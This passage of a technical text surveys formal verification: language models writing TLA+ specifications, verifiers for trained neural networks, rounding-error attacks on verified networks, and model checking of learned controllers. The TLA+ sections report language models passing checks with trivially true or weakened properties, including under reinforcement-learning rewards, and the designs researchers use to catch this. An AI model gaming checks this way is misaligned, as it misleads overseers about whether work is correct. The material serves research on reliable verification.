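Writing a faithful model of a large program can take experts months, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models can do it. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested this on eleven real systems. They gave a language model the source code and a list of the actions that the TLA+ model had to include. They then measured four things:

- Does the result follow the grammar of TLA+?
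- Does it run without errors?
- How many of the program's logged actions does it reproduce, according to trace validation?
- How many of the expected safety and liveness requirements does it satisfy?

They asked four language models from mid-2025. All of them did well on a spinlock, a simple lock that a waiting process keeps testing until it is free. The program for it has 213 lines. Etcd Raft, a widely used implementation of the Raft protocol, has 2,159 lines, and there only Claude Sonnet 4 produced TLA+ good enough for the last two measurements:

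| System and method, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Actions reproduced | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, written directly | 100% | 100% |
| Etcd Raft, written directly | 8% | 69% |
| Etcd Raft, translated statement by statement | 15% | 92% |

The last row shows that a model can pass most of its checks and still match the program poorly. This model satisfied more than nine in ten of the requirements but reproduced fewer than one in six of the program's actions. An engineer who saw only the model checker's results might have thought Etcd was nearly correct.

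Cheng and colleagues also found that the generated models violated 42% of the liveness requirements but only 8% of the safety requirements. They conclude that language models are weak at reasoning about time, and they found that missing or wrong fairness assumptions were a significant cause. A simpler reason may also be that some of the generated models are incomplete. A model that leaves out much of what a system does has fewer ways to do something bad, so it tends to satisfy safety requirements. A liveness requirement is met only if something eventually happens, and an incomplete model may lack the steps that lead to it.

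In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked three language models released in 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to write TLA+ for the same 100 systems from English descriptions instead of programs. TLC accepted 30 of the 300 results, or 10%. This figure understates how well the language models did, because in 64% of the failures the TLA+ followed the grammar but didn't use the names the test expected, which the language models had to guess. In describing a clock, for instance, one language model called the main formula "Spec" where the test looked for "HC". When the researchers supplied the names, TLC accepted 18.7% of the results overall and 26% of those from Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three.

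In another way, the 10% figure is too high. The test specifies which properties TLC should check, but the language model also writes their definitions, so it can make the properties easy to satisfy. Bisharat and colleagues examined the 30 accepted results and found that in nine, the modelled system never left its initial state. In another nine, TLC checked only that each variable had a value of the right type, such as a whole number. That leaves 12 results, or 4% of the 300, in which the modelled system left its initial state and TLC checked a property of its behaviour.

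They also report a stricter figure of 1.7%, which is hard to interpret. To get it, they took each property that TLC had confirmed in every state, replaced it with "true", and ran TLC again. They counted a result as meaningful only if the check now failed. But every state satisfies "true", so this replacement can't by itself make a check fail. Any failure must have had another cause, perhaps that the model used the same definition somewhere in its transitions.

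Trivial properties become a bigger danger when researchers train a language model with TLC's verdict as the reward, because the model can earn the reward for any system by writing a property that is always true. Spencer and colleagues therefore gave the full reward only if TLC found a violation after a small change to the property. For example, if a counter runs from 0 to N, the property "the counter is between 0 and N" becomes false when the 0 in it changes to 1, but the property "true" contains nothing to change. Some trivial properties still pass this test, such as x = x, because one of the possible changes turns it into x ≠ x, which is always false. After training, their language model solved 9 of 30 problems. TLC accepted seven results from a variant trained by another method, but one of them had a property that was always true.

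Spencer and colleagues compare their 30% with an average of 8.6% for 25 untrained language models, which they take from *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). The two figures come from different sets of problems, so they don't show how much the training helped. The earlier study tried four ways of phrasing the request, and under three of them no specification passed TLC. Missing modules and directory clashes caused those failures, so the zero scores don't measure the models' ability.

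All these tests used language models that were small or from 2025, and most allowed only one or a few attempts. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on a problem until the results agreed. The agents infer requirements from a system's code, documents and bug reports, and write a TLA+ model of whatever these requirements depend on. They compare the model with logged runs and correct the model or the logging until the two match. When TLC finds a violation, the agents try to reproduce it in the real program.

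The researchers combine both checks because an agent can cheat on either. It could pass trace validation with a model that allows everything, but TLC would then find violations. A model that does almost nothing could pass TLC but wouldn't match the logs. An agent might still weaken the requirements, so it has to cite the code, comment or bug report each one came from.

Cheng and colleagues say they found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB and Etcd. They had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. They say none are false alarms, because they reproduced every bug in the program itself. This study and SysMoBench were less than a year apart and shared several researchers. The agents that found these bugs had both much better language models and far more feedback, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these made the difference.

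The confirmed bugs show that a violation found in such a model is often worth acting on. A pass is harder to confirm because it gives no failing run to replay. An agent may have left out a detail that would have exposed a bug, and the logs may not contain a run in which that detail matters.

The requirements are even harder to confirm. In textbook Raft, a server may report an entry as committed only after a majority of servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB can report it once a majority hold it in memory, which is faster but risks losing the entry. The agents learned from the program's revision history that its developers had chosen this deliberately, so the agents replaced the textbook requirement with a weaker one. That was the right decision here. But if the developers had made the same change by mistake and described it the same way, the agents would probably have accepted it too, and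 TLC would have confirmed that the program met the mistaken requirement.

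## Checking a trained neural network

A neural network's whole computation is finite and fully known, because the file that stores the network contains every number it uses. Even so, model checking methods that work for protocols and device drivers do badly on trained networks, because a training procedure chose the numbers and nobody can say what most of them stand for. Researchers have developed other methods that can answer precise questions about some networks with millions of parameters. But some of the resulting proofs don't hold for the networks people actually run, because computers round numbers.

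### Layers, weights and ReLUs

A network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through several layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and adds one more fixed number, its bias. It then applies an activation function to the result. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, concentrate on a very common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

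ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If z is positive, the ReLU is active and leaves z unchanged. If z is negative, the ReLU is inactive and outputs 0. Without activation functions, the layers together would amount to a single layer of weighted sums.

When a network classifies images, its last layer usually has one node for each possible answer, and the highest-scoring node gives the network's answer. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights and biases, called parameters, to improve the answers.

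### Why there is little to abstract

Such a network corresponds to a very simple Kripke structure. Each input starts a path that goes through the layers once and then stays at the output, and there are no processes whose steps could occur in different orders. The network is hard to check because it has so many possible inputs. A small grey-scale image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With 256 levels of brightness per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 1,889 digits. Even if we only change each pixel of one image by at most one level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images to check, or about 10³⁷⁴.

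An engineer modeling a shared printer can leave out the documents' contents because she knows they don't affect whether two processes print at once. With a trained network, she usually doesn't know which of the thousands of intermediate values she could ignore, and each may feed into every node of the next layer.

The only conditions that predicate abstraction can start from in a neural network are the ReLUs. Each ReLU works like the statement "if z is negative, replace it with 0", so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ paths. As with ordinary programs, a checker may be able to handle many of these paths at once.

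### Local robustness

Verifiers for trained networks usually check whether every input in a given region produces an output in a given set. A counterexample is a single input, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input.

Sometimes the region and the set come directly from the task. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers about its own aircraft and another aircraft, and either recommends a turn or reports "clear of conflict". It should always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Engineers can describe both situations as limits on the five numbers.

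Nobody knows how to write such limits for "all pictures of a 7". Researchers therefore mostly check local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image don't change the network's answer. Let x⁰ be the image, t the network's answer for it, and ε the largest change allowed in any pixel. The network is locally robust at x⁰ if

for every image x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the score of t is higher than the score of every other answer.

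Many networks fail this test even when ε is too small for people to see the difference between the two images. An image that changes the network's answer in this way is called an adversarial example.

Local robustness doesn't require t to be the right answer, so a network that answers "7" to everything is locally robust at every image. A useful network also can't be locally robust everywhere. Someone could turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8 in many steps, none of which changes any pixel by more than ε. If the network were locally robust at every image along the way, it would give the 3 and the 8 the same answer. Researchers therefore check robustness at a sample of images where they want the answer to be stable.

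### Ranges, cases and a false alarm

A network with two inputs is enough to show how verifiers work. Let x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and let

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The claim is that y is at most 3.

The simplest method calculates a range for each value, one layer at a time. Since x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, h1 lies between 0 and 2, and so does h2. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 4, which isn't enough to prove the claim.

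This is a false alarm. For y to be 4, both h1 and h2 would have to be 2. But h1 is 2 only if x2 = 1, and h2 is 2 only if x2 = −1. The ranges don't record that h1 and h2 depend on the same x2. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such approximations can lead to "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

A verifier can avoid the false alarm by considering separately each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. In each case, y is an ordinary linear expression:

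| h1 | h2 | y | Upper limit for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

So y is never more than 2, and the claim is true. The procedure resembles abstraction refinement, because a coarse description causes a false alarm and splitting it removes the alarm. But the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU.

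### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a network can encode a Boolean formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or not b or c" is false only if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. With one such ReLU per clause, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true.

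The requirement can rule out fractional inputs because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast for every network could therefore quickly decide whether a given Boolean formula has a solution.

According to Katz and colleagues, earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes between the input and the output. Their own program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It searches for a counterexample by starting with values that may break some of the constraints and repairing them one at a time. For the false claim that y is always less than 1.5 in the network above, the search might go roughly like this:

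1. Set everything to 0. Now y is too small for a counterexample.
2. Raise h1 to 1.5, which makes y = 1.5. But h1 should equal ReLU(x1 + x2), which is still 0.
3. Set x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, so that x1 + x2 = 1.5. Now h2 should be 0.5, but it is still 0.
4. Raise h2 to 0.5, which makes y = 2. All the constraints hold, so the input (1, 0.5) is a counterexample.

Reluplex splits its search into cases only when it has to, and Katz and colleagues found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs. They used it to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each.

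### Straight-line bounds

Most of the leading verifiers today combine cases with better bounds. Instead of giving each ReLU a fixed range, they bound it by straight lines. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the line z/2 + 1, which meets it at both ends. In the example, this gives

- h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
- h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

When we add these, x2 cancels and leaves y ≤ x1 + 2. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3, which proves the original claim without splitting into cases.

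To prove that y is at most 2.5, the verifier also has to split the problem into cases. If h1 is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so this case is finished. If h1 is active, the line for h2 gives only y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, and the right side can still be 3. The verifier splits this case again by whether h2 is active and finds that y is at most 2 either way. This leaves three final cases instead of four. The method is called branch and bound, and it can save much work in a large network because a good bound may settle a case that would otherwise split into millions.

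The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. A ReLU also needs a line below it, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. The verifier adjusts α for each ReLU to get the tightest bound on the output. The β part accounts for the verifier's assumptions in each case, for example that x1 + x2 is positive. Graphics processors can calculate the bounds for many cases at once.

A verifier is sound if it never approves a false claim, and complete if it settles every claim in its class given enough time. With exact arithmetic, methods that use only ranges and straight lines are sound but not complete. Splitting on as many ReLUs as necessary makes them complete for ReLU networks.

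### What current verifiers can settle

Developers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools for the following year. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182. Its results on seven of the 24 groups of questions show how much they vary:

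| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |
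| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure depends heavily on which questions people submitted. Almost a third of the questions are about sentence classifiers, and without these the figure falls to 91%. For CIFAR-100, the proposers had removed images that a simple bound could settle, so the tools look worse than they would on randomly chosen images.

Progress on ACAS Xu is easier to judge because the questions have stayed the same. The first attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. For a quarter of the questions, the prototype network violated the requirement being checked.

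The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it. Some of these questions allowed only a single pixel to change. If few ReLUs can switch between active and inactive over the allowed inputs, the network is almost linear there, and straight-line bounds are tight.

Difficulty also depends on how a network calculates its output. One group of questions came from the tool ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A network can also be rewritten to make it easier to verify. In the two-input example, y always equals x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), and calculating ranges for this expression immediately gives the exact limit of 2. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a theorem that similar replacements exist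 for networks in general, but constructing one probably takes exponential effort.

Researchers can instead train networks to be easier to verify. For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 questions. However, the networks were not very accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten possible answers, the most accurate network classified 85% of the images correctly. For 60% of the images, its answer was provably correct even if each pixel changed by up to 2 of its 255 steps of brightness. With 8 steps, the figures for the same design were 58% and 35%.

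These percentages summarize what the verifier proved about images close to each test image. Expecting similar percentages for images that people submit in future requires a statistical inference from the test sample.

### Transformers and language

Language models are usually transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks. A transformer's attention layers average values from different parts of the input, using weights that, unlike ordinary weights, depend on the input. The network calculates a score for each part, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The verifier must therefore handle the exponentials in softmax and the products of weights and values that both vary with the input. Splitting into a finite number of cases doesn't make these operations linear.

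Suppose two scores, s1 and s2, each lie between −1 and 1. The second weight is e^s2 / (e^s1 + e^s2). If a verifier calculates separate ranges for the top and bottom of this fraction, it gets an upper limit of about 3.7, although a weight can't be more than 1. The true maximum is about 0.88, which occurs when s1 = −1 and s2 = 1.

Several papers from 2026 aim for more precise results for transformers. *Vertex-Softmax* uses exact optimisation of the softmax function, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* uses abstraction refinement. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* focuses on the attention layers.

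The two vision transformers in the competition were deliberately small, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each pixel could change by only 1 step out of 255. Even so, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 claims. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 were true, but this needs confirmation. The proposers had removed images for which they could find adversarial examples, so a faulty verifier that approved everything could have scored 200. ACT also lost points for ten answers on other claims.

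OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as either of these transformers. Checking it would be difficult both because of its size and because someone would have to state which outputs are acceptable.

The work on sentence classifiers avoids the problem of size by verifying only a small network that uses a language model's output. One such classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. It receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers derived from the language model's output. Generated rephrasings of a sentence therefore become points in a 30-dimensional space, and the property to be verified was that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those points.

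All 1,080 of these questions had an answer, and 61% of the claims were false. But a proof covers only the classifier, not the language model in front of it. A user may choose a rephrasing outside the box. The box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be one that no user could produce, much like a spurious counterexample in an abstract model.

### How rounding can defeat a proof

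Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that results can then depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (10⁹ − 10⁹) + 1 gives 1, but (10⁹ + 1) − 10⁹ gives 0 because 10⁹ + 1 rounds to 10⁹.

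Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that would be complete if its arithmetic were exact. Their attack has three steps:

1. Take an image at which MIPVerify reports that the network is robust, and darken it until the verifier only just reports this.
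2. Use the verifier to find an image in the permitted region at which the network comes as close as possible to changing its answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to this image, of at most about two ten-millionths of the brightness range at a time, until the running network gives a different answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each set, using five programs that run the networks on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, with some successes on every program. One program used a faster method with larger rounding errors, and half of the attempts on it succeeded.

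All five programs used the same weights but rounded differently, so Jia and Rinard had to attack each one separately. The weights alone therefore don't determine exactly what a running network computes. Jia and Rinard point out that the robustness claim isn't fully defined until someone specifies the arithmetic down to the last bit.

The electronics in these experiments worked correctly, but as with the bugs around the verified servers, the running system didn't behave as the proof assumed. The theorem is about a network that calculates with real numbers, and the network that runs on a computer only approximates this arithmetic. This gap is easy to miss because a trained network seems ideal for mathematical proof, since its file appears to describe it completely.

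The attacks worked on images chosen to lie almost exactly on the boundary between two answers. For most images, the network's scores are probably far enough apart that such small rounding errors don't matter. Jia and Rinard argue that a small safety margin, such as verifying robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, provides no guarantee, because rounding errors can have much larger effects in some networks.

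They built such a network. One of its nodes should never become active, and the straight-line verifier CROWN reports that it doesn't. When the network runs, however, rounding errors can activate the node and change the answer. Later layers can multiply the difference by ten million, making it look like an ordinary difference in scores. The attack worked on all five programs. It could matter if a company accepts networks from outsiders on the basis of a robustness check. Zombori and colleagues also attacked a complete verifier in *Fooling a complete neural network verifier* (2021).

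CROWN did better on the networks that Jia and Rinard had not designed to fool it. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images of digits but for none of the darkened ones. Because its bounds are loose, it can't prove claims that are only just true, which partly protects it from rounding errors.

### What verifiers do about rounding

A verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds by always rounding upper limits up and lower limits down. The French verifier PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. But the size of the errors depends on how the network runs, so a proof that holds for one program running the network may not hold for another. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers state which programs their results cover.

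*No Soundness in the Real World* argues that verifiers usually described as sound have the wrong target, because they bound the network's output in exact arithmetic, not the output of the network people use. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals directly with networks run in floating-point arithmetic.

Another solution is to change the network so that the program can remove its rounding errors. Suppose all the weights and intermediate values are multiples of fixed steps, so that every exact sum is a multiple of 0.25. If the program returns 0.7500003 and its error is always less than 0.125, the exact result must be 0.75, and the program can round to that value before computing the next layer. The verifier and the running network then agree exactly, much as a model of a chip can match its circuit description. But Jia and Rinard note that researchers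 have studied robust training much less for such networks.

Exact agreement doesn't make a network robust. The competition included three traffic sign classifiers that use mostly the values +1 and −1. Of 45 robustness claims about them, α,β-CROWN refuted 36 and proved none.

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which tool has won the competition. Ladner and colleagues run each reported counterexample on a fixed version of a standard program. The input has to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output violates the claim only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but so do tools that reported the claim as true. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule for such borderline cases can be independent of the program that runs the network.

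False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer, but the organisers usually know that a reported proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, SobolBox, reports claims as true after trying many inputs, a method its developer describes as unsound.

The competition therefore includes some questions with known answers, such as questions about networks that encode Boolean formulas. Another set of 60 questions has counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. On that set, α,β-CROWN lost points for one answer and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, lost points for eight. Vibecheck lost no points on the set and came second overall, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

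Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce a certificate for every claim they report as true. A small program could then check the certificate with exact arithmetic, so users wouldn't have to trust the verifier's rounding, though they would still need to know how the network rounds when it runs.

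## Checking learned systems that act over time

When a trained network steers a car or a robot, it runs repeatedly, and each command changes its next input. The network and the machine together form a system with states and paths, so engineers can ask what always or eventually happens. They can bound the machine's motion, compute the probability of a failure, learn a model from the system's behaviour, or run the system many times and count the failures. Researchers have recently applied several of these methods to programs in which a language model chooses the actions.

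### Bounding the motion

Suppose a network sets a car's acceleration every tenth of a second, based on the car's speed and the distance to the car in front. The car in front suddenly slows down. To prove that the cars stay a safe distance apart for the next five seconds, a verifier works through fifty control periods:

1. It starts with a set that contains every state in which the cars may begin.
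2. It bounds the network's command over this set, as a verifier for a single network does.
3. From the equations of motion, it computes a set that contains every state the cars can reach during the period under any of these commands.
4. If this set contains no unsafe state, the verifier takes the states possible at the end of the period and returns to step 2.

Researchers call this closed-loop reachability. The computed sets usually contain some states that the cars can't reach, and the computation for the next period starts from those too, so the errors accumulate. Suppose the state is a number x between −1 and 1, and each step adds the network's output, −x/2, to it, so the true value halves every time. A verifier that keeps only ranges adds a number between −0.5 and 0.5 to a number between −1 and 1, and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true value is within 0.001 of zero,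 but the computed range extends to almost 58 on either side.

A better verifier also records how the output depends on x. If it establishes that the output is −x/2 with an error of at most 0.1, then the next value is x/2 with the same error, and the range shrinks towards 0.2 on either side of zero. A verifier can also split the starting set into smaller boxes and treat each separately.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on twelve control tasks. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof on four of them, with two versions of the robot task:

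| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Robot, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | no proof | no result |
| Robot, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no result | no proof | no result |

The robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Its two controllers are the same size, but training one on whole sets of inputs instead of single points made it much easier to verify. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for that controller and 640 for the other. In the docking task, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. Simulations looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew until it was useless. JuliaReach found a proof only after its developers halved the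 range of starting speeds.

A proof covers every starting state in the set, which no number of tests could do, but it holds only up to the time limit and only if the equations describe the real motion. The equations may also have to describe how people act. In another task, networks advise a pilot who is descending towards an aircraft about 130 feet below. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. For a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that they do if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advice permits, but refuted it for a pilot who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

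At 19.5 feet per second, both pilots are safe. But the task is to check every possible pilot, and these two proofs don't cover one who varies his choices. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest now isn't necessarily the most dangerous in the long run, because it may change the next advice.

Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required position in time, but immrax found a violation. These results are compatible because the tools analyzed different systems. Immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the other tools assume that it does so only once per control period.

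None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons. VGG-16, which verifiers can handle in isolation for some questions, is far larger.

### Computing the probability of a failure

Some systems can't avoid every failure, so engineers want to know how likely a failure is. They can model a system's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which each action available in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A policy is a rule for choosing the actions, and a trained network can serve as one. Fixing the policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain, in which every transition has a probability.

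Suppose each attempt by a robot to pick up a part succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. Otherwise nothing changes and the robot tries again. Let p be the probability that it eventually crashes. It can crash at once, or repeat and face the same probability again, so

p = 0.01 + 0.09p

and p = 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. A probabilistic model checker solves such equations for all the states together. An ordinary model checker would report only that a crash is possible. It would also reject the claim that the robot eventually succeeds or crashes, because on one path the robot repeats the attempt forever. That path has probability zero, so here the probabilities do the work of a fairness constraint.

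*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects trained networks to the probabilistic model checker Storm. The tool starts in the initial state, gets an action from the network, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It therefore builds only the part of the model that the network's actions can reach. In one test, an agent had to avoid two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full model had about 119 million transitions, too many for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, while the part reachable under the network's actions had 29 million. The tool took 52 minutes to build this smaller model and less than four minutes to check it, but the check failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

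The size of the network hardly matters, because the tool uses only the actions the network outputs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to networks that choose actions probabilistically. The network must choose based on the current state alone, and the states and actions must be discrete.

Gross and colleagues also trained a network to fetch a frisbee from a frozen lake. The standard lake looks like this:

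| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | ice | ice | ice |
| Row 2 | ice | water | ice | water |
| Row 3 | ice | ice | ice | water |
| Row 4 | water | ice | ice | frisbee |

The agent moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. Storm found that the trained agent falls into the water with probability 0.18. Solving the equations for the best action on every square shows that the lowest probability any policy can achieve on this lake is 3/17, which is also about 0.18, so the result is not a sign of poor training.

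The tool can also handle missing information. In a taxi task, if the fuel sensor can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the network would choose at any of those levels. Storm then returns a best and a worst probability instead of a single number.

These results are exact for the model, but they depend on the probabilities someone supplies. If the robot in the first example crashes on 2% of its attempts instead of 1%, and succeeds on 89%, the chance of an eventual crash doubles to 2.2%.

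### Shielding

In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shielding, a way to prevent a learning agent from violating a safety requirement. A program uses a model to compute which actions keep the requirement true, and blocks the rest. It can do this during and after training.

The computation resembles the one for AG, except that the agent can choose its actions. The program starts with all the safe states and removes any state where every available action might lead to an unsafe or already removed state. It repeats this until a round removes nothing. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in the remaining states.

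On the frozen lake, the first round removes the square in row 2, column 3, because it lies between two holes and any move from it may end in one. The second round removes the square below it. After five rounds, only the top row and the frisbee's own square are left, and the only action the shield allows in the top row is to push against the upper edge. The agent therefore slides back and forth along the edge forever, never falling in but never reaching the frisbee. Nils Jansen and colleagues later described probabilistic shields, which block an action only if its risk is too high.

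With a shield, the safety argument doesn't depend on the network. Engineers can retrain or replace the network, and the requirement still holds as long as the model correctly describes what each action can lead to.

### Learning the model from behaviour

When no model of a system is available, a program can try to learn one. Dana Angluin's L* (1987) learns a finite automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the system accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a sequence on which it is wrong.

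Suppose the system accepts sequences of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s:

1. L* asks about the empty sequence. The system accepts it, which gives the first state.
2. It asks about 0 and 1. The system accepts 0 but rejects 1, so 1 must lead to a second state.
3. It asks about 10 and 11. The system rejects 10 and accepts 11, so in the second state a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads back to the first state.
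4. It proposes this automaton and asks whether it is equivalent to the system.

If the system also rejects every sequence with more than fifty 1s, all the answers in the first three steps stay the same. Only the equivalence query can reveal the difference, and a system that only accepts or rejects sequences can't answer that query, so someone has to run tests instead. Testing can be very slow even for a small system. A lock with ten keys that opens on one six-digit code needs only seven states, but a tester may have to try a million codes to open it.

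Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis combined learning with model checking in black box checking. A model checker examines the learned automaton, and if it finds a counterexample, a tester runs it on the real system. If the system fails in the same way, the error is real. If it doesn't, the automaton was wrong, and the learning algorithm L* can correct it. Adaptive model checking, by Groce, Peled and Yannakakis, starts from an existing model that may be out of date. In both methods, a failure on the real system proves an error, but if the learned automaton passes its check, the system may still fail on a sequence that nobody tested.

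*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L* to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. The program answers membership queries just by running the network. For equivalence queries, it divides the possible lists of numbers into regions and treats each region as a state, which produces a second automaton. When the two automata disagree about a sequence, the program runs the network on it. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the program gives L* the sequence as a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions are too coarse, and the program splits one. The program stops when the automata agree, although both may still be wrong about the network.

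In one experiment, the networks had learned to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. Random tests are weak here because balanced sequences are rare. The sequence "(())", for example, is only one of 614,656 sequences of four symbols. For one of the networks, random testing produced an automaton that handled parentheses nested two deep and agreed with the network on 87% of its training sequences. The new method produced one that handled a depth of eight and agreed on 99.98%. It also found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly.

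Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences. The method quickly showed that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the method couldn't produce a good automaton for this network. The last one it generated had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training sequences.

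Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on 54 random automata and recovered the original language exactly in 36 cases. In one case, the search stopped with a two-state automaton that didn't match the network well. An engineer who model checked that automaton would have got a result that was correct for the automaton but might not hold for the network.

### Counting failures

Statistical model checking doesn't need a model of the system. A program runs the system many times, checks each run against the requirement, and reports the fraction of runs that satisfy it. As with the oven's logs, a requirement that something eventually happen needs a deadline.

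A bound by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding determines how many runs are enough. To estimate a probability with an error of at most ε, except for a chance δ of being further off, it suffices to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

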